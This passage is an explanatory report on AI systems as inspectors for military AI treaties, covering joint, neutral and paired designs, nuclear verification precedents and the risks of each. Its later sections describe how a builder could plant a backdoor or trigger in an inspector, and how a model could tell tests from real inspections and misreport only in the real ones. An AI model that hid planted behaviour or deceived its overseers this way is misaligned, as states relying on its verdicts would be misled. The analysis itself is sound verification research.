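# Joint, neutral and paired national AI inspectors for military AI agreements

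## What an AI inspector would do, and three ways to set one up

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines one state's logs, code and AI models and gives a verdict on whether that state is keeping an agreement to limit military AI. The state being inspected is the host, and the rival that wants the assurance is the inspecting state. In an agreement between two rivals, each state has both roles. Software might do this job where people could not, because a large data centre holds far more records than a visiting team could read, and few militaries would let a rival's officers read them anyway.

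Rivals could build an inspector together, leave the work to a neutral body, or each run their own and act only on findings that the two inspectors share. Nobody has reported a working inspector of any of these three kinds for military AI. The evidence comes from nuclear and chemical arms control, research on AI models and a small body of recent proposals.

### Why a state wants proof

A state that limits its military AI takes a risk if its rival does not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, notes that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage, so states may refuse limits they cannot trust others to keep.

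*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain the problem. In this game, both players do better if both keep a promise than if both break it, but each does better still by breaking it alone. If they play once, both cheat. If they play repeatedly, cooperation can last because a player who cheats faces punishment in later rounds, but this threat works only if the other player notices the cheating.

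A calculation with invented payoffs shows how much the speed of detection matters. Each state earns 3 points a year when both keep the agreement, 1 point when both break it, and 5 points when it cheats while the other complies. A state values next year's points at δ times this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1. If a state cheats, its rival notices after k years and then abandons the agreement for good. Cheating therefore earns 5 points a year for k years and 1 point a year afterwards, so complying is at least as good when δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. This requires δ to be at least 0.5 if detection takes one year and at least 0.84 if it takes four. With four-year detection, a somewhat impatient government will cheat.

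States have sometimes signed arms agreements without a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because, as Harack and colleagues recount, the great powers thought hidden violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. But states spent decades on the verification problem before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Military AI is probably more like chemical weapons in this respect, since governments expect it to matter in war.

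Not every agreement needs an inspector. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had none because negotiators thought no state could hide a fleet under construction. Computation is much easier to hide. A satellite can photograph a data centre, its power lines and its cooling plant, but the same chips could train a supply-planning model one month and a targeting model the next while the building looked the same from above. Hacking and espionage can reveal more, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they can reliably and continuously show everything a rival computes. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a weaker supplement to other methods, such as security features inside chips, devices that monitor chips from outside, and whistleblower programmes.

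Even measurements taken inside a facility can mislead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that if a well-resourced state tried to conceal what its chips were doing, a verifier would struggle to tell from measures such as power consumption. An inspecting state therefore needs the host's cooperation, but any access it is given can also expose the host's secrets.

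### Which agreements states could check

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify possible AI agreements today and after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after the five years. Verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons was rated "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort.

Data centres are easier to inspect than weapons, mostly because of the hardware. A data centre stays in one place, so the parties can inspect its equipment and then keep watch over it, whereas a weapon moves and its owner has strong reasons to keep rivals away from it. Inspection is therefore more likely to work for an agreement that covers the training of military models in data centres than for one that covers how a drone behaves in the field, even if the drone is what worries people.

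The assessment deliberately makes harsh assumptions. It assumes that a state can split the training of a large model across many sites with little loss, that better algorithms will soon get much more out of each chip, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. If any of these assumptions is wrong, verification gets easier. But the five years begin only when governments commit money and political will, and until then AI computations stay largely unverifiable.

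It is also a judgement, which 27 authors reached by reading the literature and talking to specialists, and nobody has tested it by building the system. Scher and Thiergart similarly think verification is likely feasible, although most of the methods need years of development first. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident, but expect a determined state to get around the chip-based methods until research has advanced substantially. The agreement among the three reports is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who each worked on one of the other two, also co-wrote the Oxford report.

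### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement would matter most, have begun to talk about AI but have announced nothing on verification. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. China's State Council confirmed both a day later, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

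On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing test methods could help later inspectors, since two states that measure models the same way have less to argue about, but it does not give either state access to the other's models.

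Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what these would be or how they would apply. In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

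VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement, so an inspector would at present have no text to check against. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that both have still to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The promise is also awkward to inspect because it concerns conduct during military operations, which makes it closer to the weapons rules in the Oxford assessment than to the data-centre rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

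### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose two rivals, State A and State B, sign an agreement that an inspector could check. It bans a defined class of workload at military data centres. A workload is one job on the chips, such as training a model or running it over a batch of data. The banned class might be training models that choose and strike targets without a human decision. Each state declares 200 workloads a year, 400 in all. The inspector gives each one a verdict of compliant, violation or undetermined.

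An inspection begins with a declaration in which State A reports that it ran a certain job on certain chips for a certain number of hours, with a certain model and data. It can do so without handing over the files by using a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string computed from a file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file's contents but lets anyone confirm later that a file is the same one.

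Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of chips obey the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An inspector that reads the 200 declared files does the first job. If State A runs a 201st workload in secret, the inspector never receives it. Finding it takes other means, including intelligence work and accounting for chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the declared workloads verifiably used 85 million of them, State B can ask whether the remaining 2.6 million would be enough for a banned job. This accounting helps only at data centres that State B knows about.

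For evidence, Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which hardware at the host's data centre produces commitments to the code, data and models while a job runs. That hardware could be the AI chips' own security features or new devices in the network that links the chips. The host later supplies the real files to a separate data centre, which both states have built and secured together so that neither can read what goes through it. The commitments show that the files are the ones the job used.

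The examination happens inside that shared data centre. The inspector could compare the logs with the code, rerun part of the job to see whether it gives the same result, and test the finished model. Scher and Thiergart list evaluations by an AI system that both parties trust as one option for this stage. They think this would be very useful because it could establish complicated facts about a model without revealing anything else, but it depends on favourable developments in AI technology. They also consider the science of model evaluation immature, so there may be properties a treaty might name that no inspector could measure.

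The inspector then gives its verdict. It needs the option of "undetermined" because evidence will sometimes be damaged, missing or ambiguous, and a forced choice would turn every such case into an accusation or an acquittal. But a cheating host could exploit this option by corrupting a log that would have revealed a violation. Baker and colleagues mention a remedy from nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has something to conceal. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. The drafters still have to distinguish refusal from accidental data loss, such as a broken disk.

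The last step is political. A verdict of "violation" against State A has no automatic effect. State B decides whether to ask for an explanation, send human inspectors, suspend its own limits or let the matter drop. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification equipment that can also enforce an agreement, for example by disabling chips, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. They also distinguish complying with a rule from achieving its purpose. If all 200 of State A's workloads fall outside the banned class, the inspector should report 200 times that State A is compliant, even if the negotiators defined the class so badly that State A has the autonomous weapon anyway.

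### Certification and authentication

Whichever design the states choose, two checks come first. State A, the host, must confirm that the inspector cannot carry out the host's secrets or harm the host's systems, which is called certification. The second check is authentication, in which State B, the inspecting state, must confirm that the inspector and the evidence are genuine and unaltered. Both terms come from nuclear arms control, where the same problem arises with radiation detectors that have to work close to a warhead.

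The two states' checks on the equipment conflict. State A wants to be the last to handle it before it reads secret files, in case State B has hidden a transmitter in it. State B also wants to be the last, in case State A has altered it to approve everything. Once the equipment has read the files, State B has good reason to take it home and check for tampering, but State A has good reason never to let it leave.

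Because the inspector is software, the two states can check that nobody has changed it since both approved it. They record a commitment to the approved version, which is a short string computed from its file, and before each inspection both confirm that the loaded version gives the same string. This doesn't show that the approved version reports its findings truthfully, which is harder to check because a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that no one can interpret just by reading them.

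Hardware is harder to check. Some AI chips already have a sealed area where only approved programs can run and neither party can see the data, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues say that no one can verify the complete structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. They are more hopeful about simple devices outside the AI chip, which two states could make together in an older type of factory or test after manufacture.

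An inspector could pass both checks and still do its job badly. Scher and Thiergart name three main difficulties in evaluating another country's models: making sure the evaluators have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluation effective. Authentication addresses the first, and certification addresses the host's part of the second. For the third, the states would have to test whether the inspector can tell a banned workload from a permitted one, using cases where they already know the answer.

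### Three designs and four risks

In a joint build, engineers from both states choose the training data, write the code, train the model and approve the final version. One inspector then examines all 400 workloads. Both states can certify and authenticate the inspector because they watched it being made, but each also had the chance to hide something in it. The nearest precedent for a joint build is a Chinese system for checking nuclear warheads.

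The second design gives the work to a body that belongs to neither state, such as an international agency or an institute in a third country. That body builds or buys the inspector, keeps it and runs it. The rivals then depend on the body's staff, funders and suppliers instead of each other's engineers, and each must let an outsider's AI examine its military files.

With paired national inspectors, each state builds its own, and both inspectors examine the same evidence on every workload. This makes authentication simpler, because State B can rely on a machine that its own people made, but certification is harder because State A must admit a machine that its rival built alone. Each inspector can give one of three answers, so every workload has nine possible pairs of verdicts. The verdicts match in only three of those pairs, and the states must settle in the agreement what happens in the other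 six.

All three designs can fail in the same four ways, though not equally easily. One is misplaced trust, where a state relies on unreliable verdicts. The inspector may simply make mistakes. If it wrongly accused one compliant workload in every hundred, two fully compliant states would face about four false accusations a year between them. Missed violations are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to recheck a workload that passed as compliant. Someone who helped make the inspector could also have deliberately trained it to pass workloads that carry a secret mark.

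Leakage occurs when an inspection reveals more than the verdict is meant to. State B should learn that workload 137 was compliant, but not which radar the model was trained to recognise. Secrets could leak through a detailed explanation attached to a verdict, a hidden channel in the equipment, or a person who works with the equipment.

In a deadlock, the states cannot reach a verdict, or cannot reach one that both accept. Paired inspectors seem the most likely to deadlock, because either can block the other, but a joint inspector also stops if one state refuses to approve an update, and a neutral body stops if a state denies it entry. If one workload in twenty ended without an accepted verdict, the two governments would have 20 open disputes at the end of the first year, and a state with something to hide might be content to add to them.

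Capture means that one party controls the inspector's findings. A state might do this openly by paying most of a neutral body's budget and choosing its director. State A might also do it secretly by altering the joint inspector's training data, and State B would then keep receiving verdicts that State A had in effect determined.

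## How two rivals would build one inspector together

In a joint build, two states agree on the rule that the inspector will check and on the data. Together they write the code, train the model, test it and seal the finished program. They then pick copies at random, some to use and some to examine. Weapons laboratories have tried many of these steps with radiation detectors for checking nuclear warheads, and a Chinese institute has proposed a version that uses a neural network.

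Normally one side supplies the equipment for an arms inspection. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material, the inspectors design and build the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. With some other systems, the host builds it and the inspecting state gets a chance, often a very limited one, to authenticate it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), by three researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, proposes that the two states develop the equipment together, so that each can design in whatever its own check will need. Under their plan, either state can veto the design. The researchers assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed, and a government that does not could use the veto to stall.

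### Agreeing on the rule and the data

Treaty language is rarely precise enough to turn directly into a program. Suppose State A and State B have banned training models that choose and strike targets without a human decision. Their engineers still have to settle whether the ban covers a model that ranks targets for an officer who has ten seconds to object. Each state would propose a definition, with examples of banned and permitted workloads. Each can privately test the other's proposal against its own military projects. A state that finds that one of its projects would be banned will probably argue for narrower wording without explaining why.

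The two rivals also have to agree on how often the inspector may be wrong, which engineers cannot decide for them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismology, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. If State A would tolerate one missed violation in twenty and State B only one in two hundred, a better inspector might satisfy both, but the builders need to know which rate to aim for.

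The inspector then needs examples of workloads labeled with the right verdict. Real examples from each military would be the most useful, but they are what each state most wants to hide. The joint team could instead make artificial examples, for instance by training small targeting models in the banned way and recording the logs. Both states can inspect every artificial example and rerun the job that produced it, but neither can easily tell whether the examples resemble what the other's military really does. If the states disagree about the right verdict on an example, they can leave it out, but the inspector will then have no training on the cases most likely to cause a dispute.

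### Writing, training and testing

Engineers from both states could write the code together, or one team could write it and the other review it. MacArthur and colleagues would forbid either state to add a "black box", any part of the design that the other does not fully understand. They also want the inspector to have few functions, simple connections between modules, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. Each state can then compile the source code on its own machines, and the two can compare results. If one state insists on a component that it will not explain, such as an encryption module from its intelligence service, work stops unless the two can find a public substitute.

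Before training, both states record cryptographic commitments to the code, the data and the model's starting values. Each then runs the same training in its own laboratory. If the two models match exactly, neither state secretly added data during the run. If they differ, the engineers have to find out whether someone tampered with the training or the two sets of chips rounded numbers differently. A match doesn't rule out planted behaviour, because data that both states approved could have caused it.

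Each state can bring test cases that the other has not seen. An inspector that judges 300 cases with known answers without a mistake has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1% on cases of that kind. If the states want no more than one false accusation in ten years across their 400 workloads a year, the error rate on compliant workloads has to be below 1 in 4,000. To show that with the same confidence, the inspector has to judge about 12,000 compliant test cases without a mistake. A state may also reject a bad result by arguing that its rival's test cases were unfair. It would help to follow Daley's recommendations for testing, which are to agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who pays, let independent groups repeat the tests, and report the uncertainty. Daley expects the more sensitive tests to require a panel that both governments trust, and two rivals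 may struggle to find one.

### Sealing the program and choosing copies

To seal the program, the states freeze the approved version and record a commitment to it, so that both can detect any later change. They then load it onto several identical machines. Under the procedure of MacArthur and colleagues, the host certifies all of these machines, and the inspecting state randomly chooses one to use in the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine. The states store the rest under joint seal as spares. The host knows it has certified whichever machine is used, and the inspecting state knows the host could not have predicted the choice.

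Suppose, for illustration, that one of ten machines is picked at random for use and three others for examination, and that an examination always finds tampering. If the host has altered one machine, it has a 10% chance of getting that machine into use undetected and a 30% chance of being caught. If it has altered two, those chances rise to 13% and 53%. With three, they are 12.5% and 71%. In each case the host is more likely to be caught than to succeed, so a host that fears exposure would probably not try.

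The odds hold only if nobody tampers with the machines between the steps. The host has to guard the machines after certification and until the inspection, and the inspecting state has to watch its chosen machine inside a building that the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood". The states could also disagree over how many machines to build and how many the inspecting state may take home.

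### The Chinese warhead inspector

In April 2025 four researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed a procedure in which the host and the inspecting state together train a neural network to tell real nuclear warheads from fakes (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*). The network inspects warheads, not AI systems, and all the evidence for the procedure comes from computer simulation.

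Some earlier methods compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. But the inspecting state cannot be sure that the template is genuine, the template may reveal secrets, and the comparison works only for warheads of the same design. The Chinese network checks whether an object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction, so it needs no template.

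Under the protocol, the host first declares its nuclear material and supervises the inspecting state as it models the declared items. The two states then run the simulations together, train the network on the results and seal it. They also prepare a set of numbered plastic rods and neutron detectors, and the inspecting state picks some at random to check. For the measurement, the host arranges the rods in a wall in a pattern it chooses, the inspecting state switches on a neutron source, and the sealed network uses the detector counts to classify the item as real or fake. The inspecting state can choose only among the rods and detectors, not among copies of the program. Lyu and colleagues do not explain how the seal would work.

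The wall is there to hide the warhead's shape. In the simulation, neutrons from the source hit a warhead 30 cm away and split some of its uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. This releases more neutrons, which pass through the wall, a 10 cm thick block of polyethylene with 400 holes in a 20-by-20 grid. Rods fill 60% of the holes, and only the host knows which ones. Behind the wall, 1,024 detectors count the neutrons by the bubbles they form in a gel-like material. The detectors contain no electronics, which makes them harder to bug. The counts showed a round object when there was no wall, but with the wall in place they no longer followed the warhead's outline. They still carried information about the uranium, because every pattern of rods fills the same share of the holes.

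One of the simulated warheads was a simplified design that other scientists had already published, with 12 kg of uranium enriched to 96.3% uranium-235. Lyu and colleagues made one fake by lowering the enrichment to 49% and another by removing 4 kg, a third of the uranium. The detectors counted markedly fewer neutrons in both cases. But these are large changes, and the paper shows no result for removing a few hundred grams.

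To test whether design details stay hidden, the researchers also simulated bulk material, pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's but in a very different form. If the network classifies these as real, as it is supposed to, they reason that its verdict depends on the amount and enrichment of the uranium and not on the design. The counts for the bulk material resembled those for the matching warhead and differed clearly from those for the fake. This is reasonable evidence that the verdict reveals little about the design. It is weaker evidence that the counts themselves reveal little, because the paper reports no attempt to reconstruct a warhead's shape from them, and the inspecting state handles the counts too. A network that accepts bulk material would also create a loophole in a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, since a host with spare uranium could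 present lumps of it for inspection and keep the weapons.

Lyu and colleagues write that training succeeds if the error rate meets the requirement, but they state neither the requirement nor the rate that the network achieved. A South China Morning Post report that ran in The Star as *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* credits the system with "extremely high accuracy" and training on "millions" of simulated components, and neither claim is in the paper. The report also says that several rounds of random checks would reduce the odds of deception to nearly zero. The paper has no such calculation for warheads. It calculates odds of 1 in 65,536 after 16 rounds for a textbook illustration in which someone has to prove that they know the password to a door in a tunnel, and a person who doesn't know it has a one-in-two chance of passing each round.

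The researchers also tested other warhead designs but, as with the bulk material, withheld the details because they are secret. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the work. Secrecy also complicates the joint build, because a government that cannot publish its designs is unlikely to want a rival's engineers to help simulate them. The two states could limit the simulations to published designs, but they would then have to rely on the network to work on warheads unlike any in its training data.

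All four researchers work at the same Chinese institute, so no rival state has yet had to accept any part of the procedure. Of the three hurdles The Star lists, China has cleared only the first, training and testing the system on sensitive data. It still has to convince its military leaders that the system would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries, above all the United States, to adopt it.

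### What Britain and Norway built

Britain and Norway went further in one respect, by building something together. In 2007 they began to develop an information barrier, which handles secret measurements inside and shows only a simple result outside. Their paper *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes how they agreed on one design and then each built a prototype from it. A detector records gamma rays from a closed container, and an electronic unit checks whether they match the declared material. The unit shows a green light if they match, or a red light if the material is absent or there is too little of it, and then deletes the data. Because an inspector sees only a coloured light, both governments considered joint design essential for trusting the equipment.

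Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them. The prototypes were therefore built to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for weapons material. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, this left the two teams free to discuss every technical problem. Engineers building an AI inspector could likewise develop it using harmless workloads, but they would still have to show that it works on dangerous ones.

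Both sides could examine most of the equipment. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and they could then take apart the one removed. After an inspection, they could check every module except the one that had processed the data. That module holds the secrets, but it is also the one an inspecting state would most want to see, because it produces the result.

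By 2015 the device could also check whether the ratio of two isotopes in a plutonium sample was above an agreed threshold. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) also describes two versions of the software. One was in Ada, which is fairly easy to read but needs a separate program, the compiler, to translate it for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the machine runs. The team wanted to find out which would be easier to authenticate. After eight years of work, Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool and expected that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

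An exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010 showed some of the reasons. Britain played the host and Norway the inspecting state. The host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but let the inspectors choose seals at random. According to *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2012), random selection only partly made up for the host's control. The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They had learned too little about the building and the container to judge whether a host could fool the detector.

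At a workshop the following year, the two governments and delegates from 13 other countries discussed what the UK–Norway Initiative calls the initialisation problem, which is how to be sure at the start that an object is what the host says it is. A jointly built AI inspector would have the same problem with the files it received. Britain and Norway, as NATO allies with little reason to deceive each other, had to deal only with security rules and misunderstandings. Rivals would have to expect deliberate tampering at every point where those difficulties arose.

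### What the United States and Russia left unfinished

The Trilateral Initiative did involve rivals. The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched it in 1996 (IAEA 2001) so that the agency could verify material from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

Their experts began to meet in December 1997. Four years later they had provisionally agreed on the technical requirements for a measuring system, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), which was written by experts from all three parties. The system would answer three yes-or-no questions: whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the plutonium's mass was above a threshold. The parties had still not set that threshold, so the first step of the joint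 build was incomplete after four years, even though the rule concerned a quantity that anyone can state in kilograms.

American experts built a first prototype and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 1999. The next summer, US experts working outside the Initiative demonstrated a second prototype, which measured six properties. The parties were still preparing contracts for a prototype that Russia would build. They mostly specified the system together and handled construction separately, and MacArthur and colleagues say the project only partially demonstrated joint development.

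An AI inspector could use several features of the agreed design. The software is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the secret measurements are stored in memory that goes blank when it loses power. A separate device cuts the power if anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement. In open mode, inspectors can see all the data from unclassified samples, while in secure mode they see only a yes or no. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so inspectors can expect the equipment they tested in open mode to behave the same way in secure mode.

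The two prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data, and the builders spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through a one-way link so that the host could not interfere with the measurement. Testing was also difficult because inspectors needed reference samples they could verify independently, but the samples most like the real material were secret.

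Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the Initiative, said that the parties never resolved how one of them could authenticate equipment without making the others trust it less, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), a seminar report from a Vienna research centre. New administrations in Washington and Moscow closed the project for political reasons in 2002. Shea said they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The two states were supposed to negotiate agreements with the IAEA to put the system to use, but never did. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

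### How long the work takes

Joint technical work on nuclear test monitoring took longer still. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley concludes that scientists from different countries can build a shared technical basis before their governments agree on a treaty, but that the work can be slow even within an established arms-control system. He thinks an AI counterpart would need short test cycles that participants can revise, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

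The nuclear projects also left no standard design to start from. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) reports that developers of information barriers had not settled on a common approach, which slowed progress. In response, it proposes a cheap single-board computer with as few parts as possible.

Two states could save time by starting with a narrow task. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. A first joint AI inspector might only check that a data centre's logs agree with its declared chip-hours. It would catch few violations, but building it would take the engineers through every step once, on a program that both sides could read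 in full.

### When the sealed object is a large model

The Chinese network takes in a fixed grid of neutron counts and gives one of two answers. Military logs and code come in too many forms for such a network, so an inspector that had to interpret them would probably be a large general model that can read text and software. That would make most of the steps above harder.

The data is one reason. Lyu and colleagues could label every simulated warhead correctly because they had decided how much uranium to put in it. A general model first learns from a very large collection of text and code, and only later from examples of the task. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read 10 trillion words. The states could search the collection with software, but then they would have to trust the software. They could avoid this by starting from an existing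 model, but State B would have to accept a black box if the model came from State A, and both states would have to accept one if it came from a company in a third country.

Repeating the training is also much more expensive for a large model. A network with 1,024 inputs, 100 units in a single middle layer and one output has 102,601 adjustable numbers, and each state could retrain it on an ordinary computer. A large model may have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and training it may take thousands of chips several weeks. Tiny rounding differences can also add up over such a long run, so the two states might end up with different models even if neither cheated.

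A bigger difficulty is that neither state would fully understand the finished inspector. The rule against black boxes assumes that someone understands each part and can explain it to the other side. Nobody can yet do that for a large model. Even for radiation detectors, *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* describes authentication and certification as challenging and time-consuming once the equipment needs a complex processor, and these processors are far simpler than a large model. The states would have to rely more on testing, but tests would cover less of what the inspector may encounter. Engineers can test a detector in small steps across a range of masses and enrichments, but they can't test an AI inspector on every program a military might write, particularly if the host writes some of them to mislead it.

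The separation between open and secure mode would also be harder to copy. A radiation detector needs no information about whether a sample is secret, but a language model reads the files themselves, and their contents may show whether it is in a test or a real inspection. A model with a planted behaviour could then pass every test and misreport only in real inspections.

Random selection would help with the hardware but not with the model. If someone has altered one of ten machines, examining a few could reveal it. But all ten hold the same model, so a flaw from training is in every copy, and taking three machines apart gives the inspecting state three chances to find the same flaw. The machines would also be much larger than a portable, battery-powered detector. Each might be a rack of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that nobody can verify the chips' complete structure without destroying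 them.

Finally, an AI inspector would not stay sealed for as long as a warhead inspector, which could remain in use for decades because uranium's properties do not change. Developers keep finding new ways to train AI models, so an inspector that recognises today's banned workloads may miss next year's. The states would then have to break the seal and repeat at least the training and testing. A state that had found a gap in the old version would have a good reason to veto the new one.

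## Hidden behaviour and unequal partners in a joint build

A builder could plant a backdoor in the joint inspector to make it pass the builder's own banned workloads. A backdoor, also called planted behaviour, is a hidden response that a model gives only when its input contains a certain signal, called the trigger. If State A planted one, the inspector would judge State B's 200 workloads a year normally, and most of State A's too, but it would pass any file that contained State A's trigger.

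A trigger can also be something that turns up naturally. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 deliberately compromised models, some of which turned hostile whenever a particular famous person was mentioned. An inspector with a similar planted trigger could make false accusations when it encounters something found only in the rival's files, such as the name of a design bureau.

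### Where a builder could hide something

Hidden behaviour could enter a model through the training data, the code, the tools that turn code into a running program, a starting model from elsewhere, or the random numbers that training begins with. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights, the large tables of numbers that the model learns. Engineers have dealt with malicious code for decades and can find it by reading the code line by line or running malware scanners. They can't read weights line by line, and a model with hidden behaviour in its weights acts normally under almost all conditions.

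Close supervision helps with some of these routes. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rivals who design hardware together should justify every choice in detail, because a builder would struggle to defend a choice made for an ulterior motive. They mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone could read both standards, but the text alone couldn't reveal why the designs were chosen.

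Asking for reasons works when a design has a few hundred choices. It works less well for one document among millions, and not at all for a string of random numbers, which are supposed to have no reason behind them.

### What the proofs cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is about what can happen when a customer pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. In one example, a bank orders a model that decides on loans, and the company keeps a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few details in it.

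One of their two main results applies to any classifier. The company can deliver a version with a backdoor, and no practical amount of querying would let the bank find a single input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden covers only querying. Someone who can read the weights might notice that the model contains something extra, but still could not work out an input that would trigger the backdoor.

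In a joint build both states have the weights, so the other result matters more. It shows that an examiner with the weights, the training data and even the random numbers cannot distinguish the model from an honestly built one in any practical amount of time. The dishonest builder runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so State B's engineers could watch every step and see nothing wrong. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and some modern encryption relies on the same assumption. A variant for a second type of network assumes that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard.

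Both types of network have only a single hidden layer. A large language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them through a long series of small corrections. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a plant in the initial random numbers would survive such training. The proof therefore does not show whether State A could hide an undetectable plant in a large inspector when State B has the weights. Using this kind of plant would also be risky for State A, because anyone who recognised one altered input could learn to alter others in the same way.

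Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about data poisoning, which means planting a behaviour through the training data. If the behaviour is planted only through the labels on poisoned examples, an examiner who has the weights, and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. This works because the examiner can learn the rule by running the training that taught it to the model again on other examples. An attacker therefore cannot use examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), planting and reconstruction succeeded or failed together.

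State B would find this hard to use before anything had gone wrong, because it would need files that carry State A's trigger, and State A has no reason to produce any until it wants to cheat. The proof also doesn't cover hidden behaviour planted through the random numbers or written directly into the weights. The method would be more useful after a leak. If a defector gave State B a batch of marked files, State B could reconstruct the rule and search several years of verdicts for other workloads that had slipped through.

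### How little poisoned data is enough

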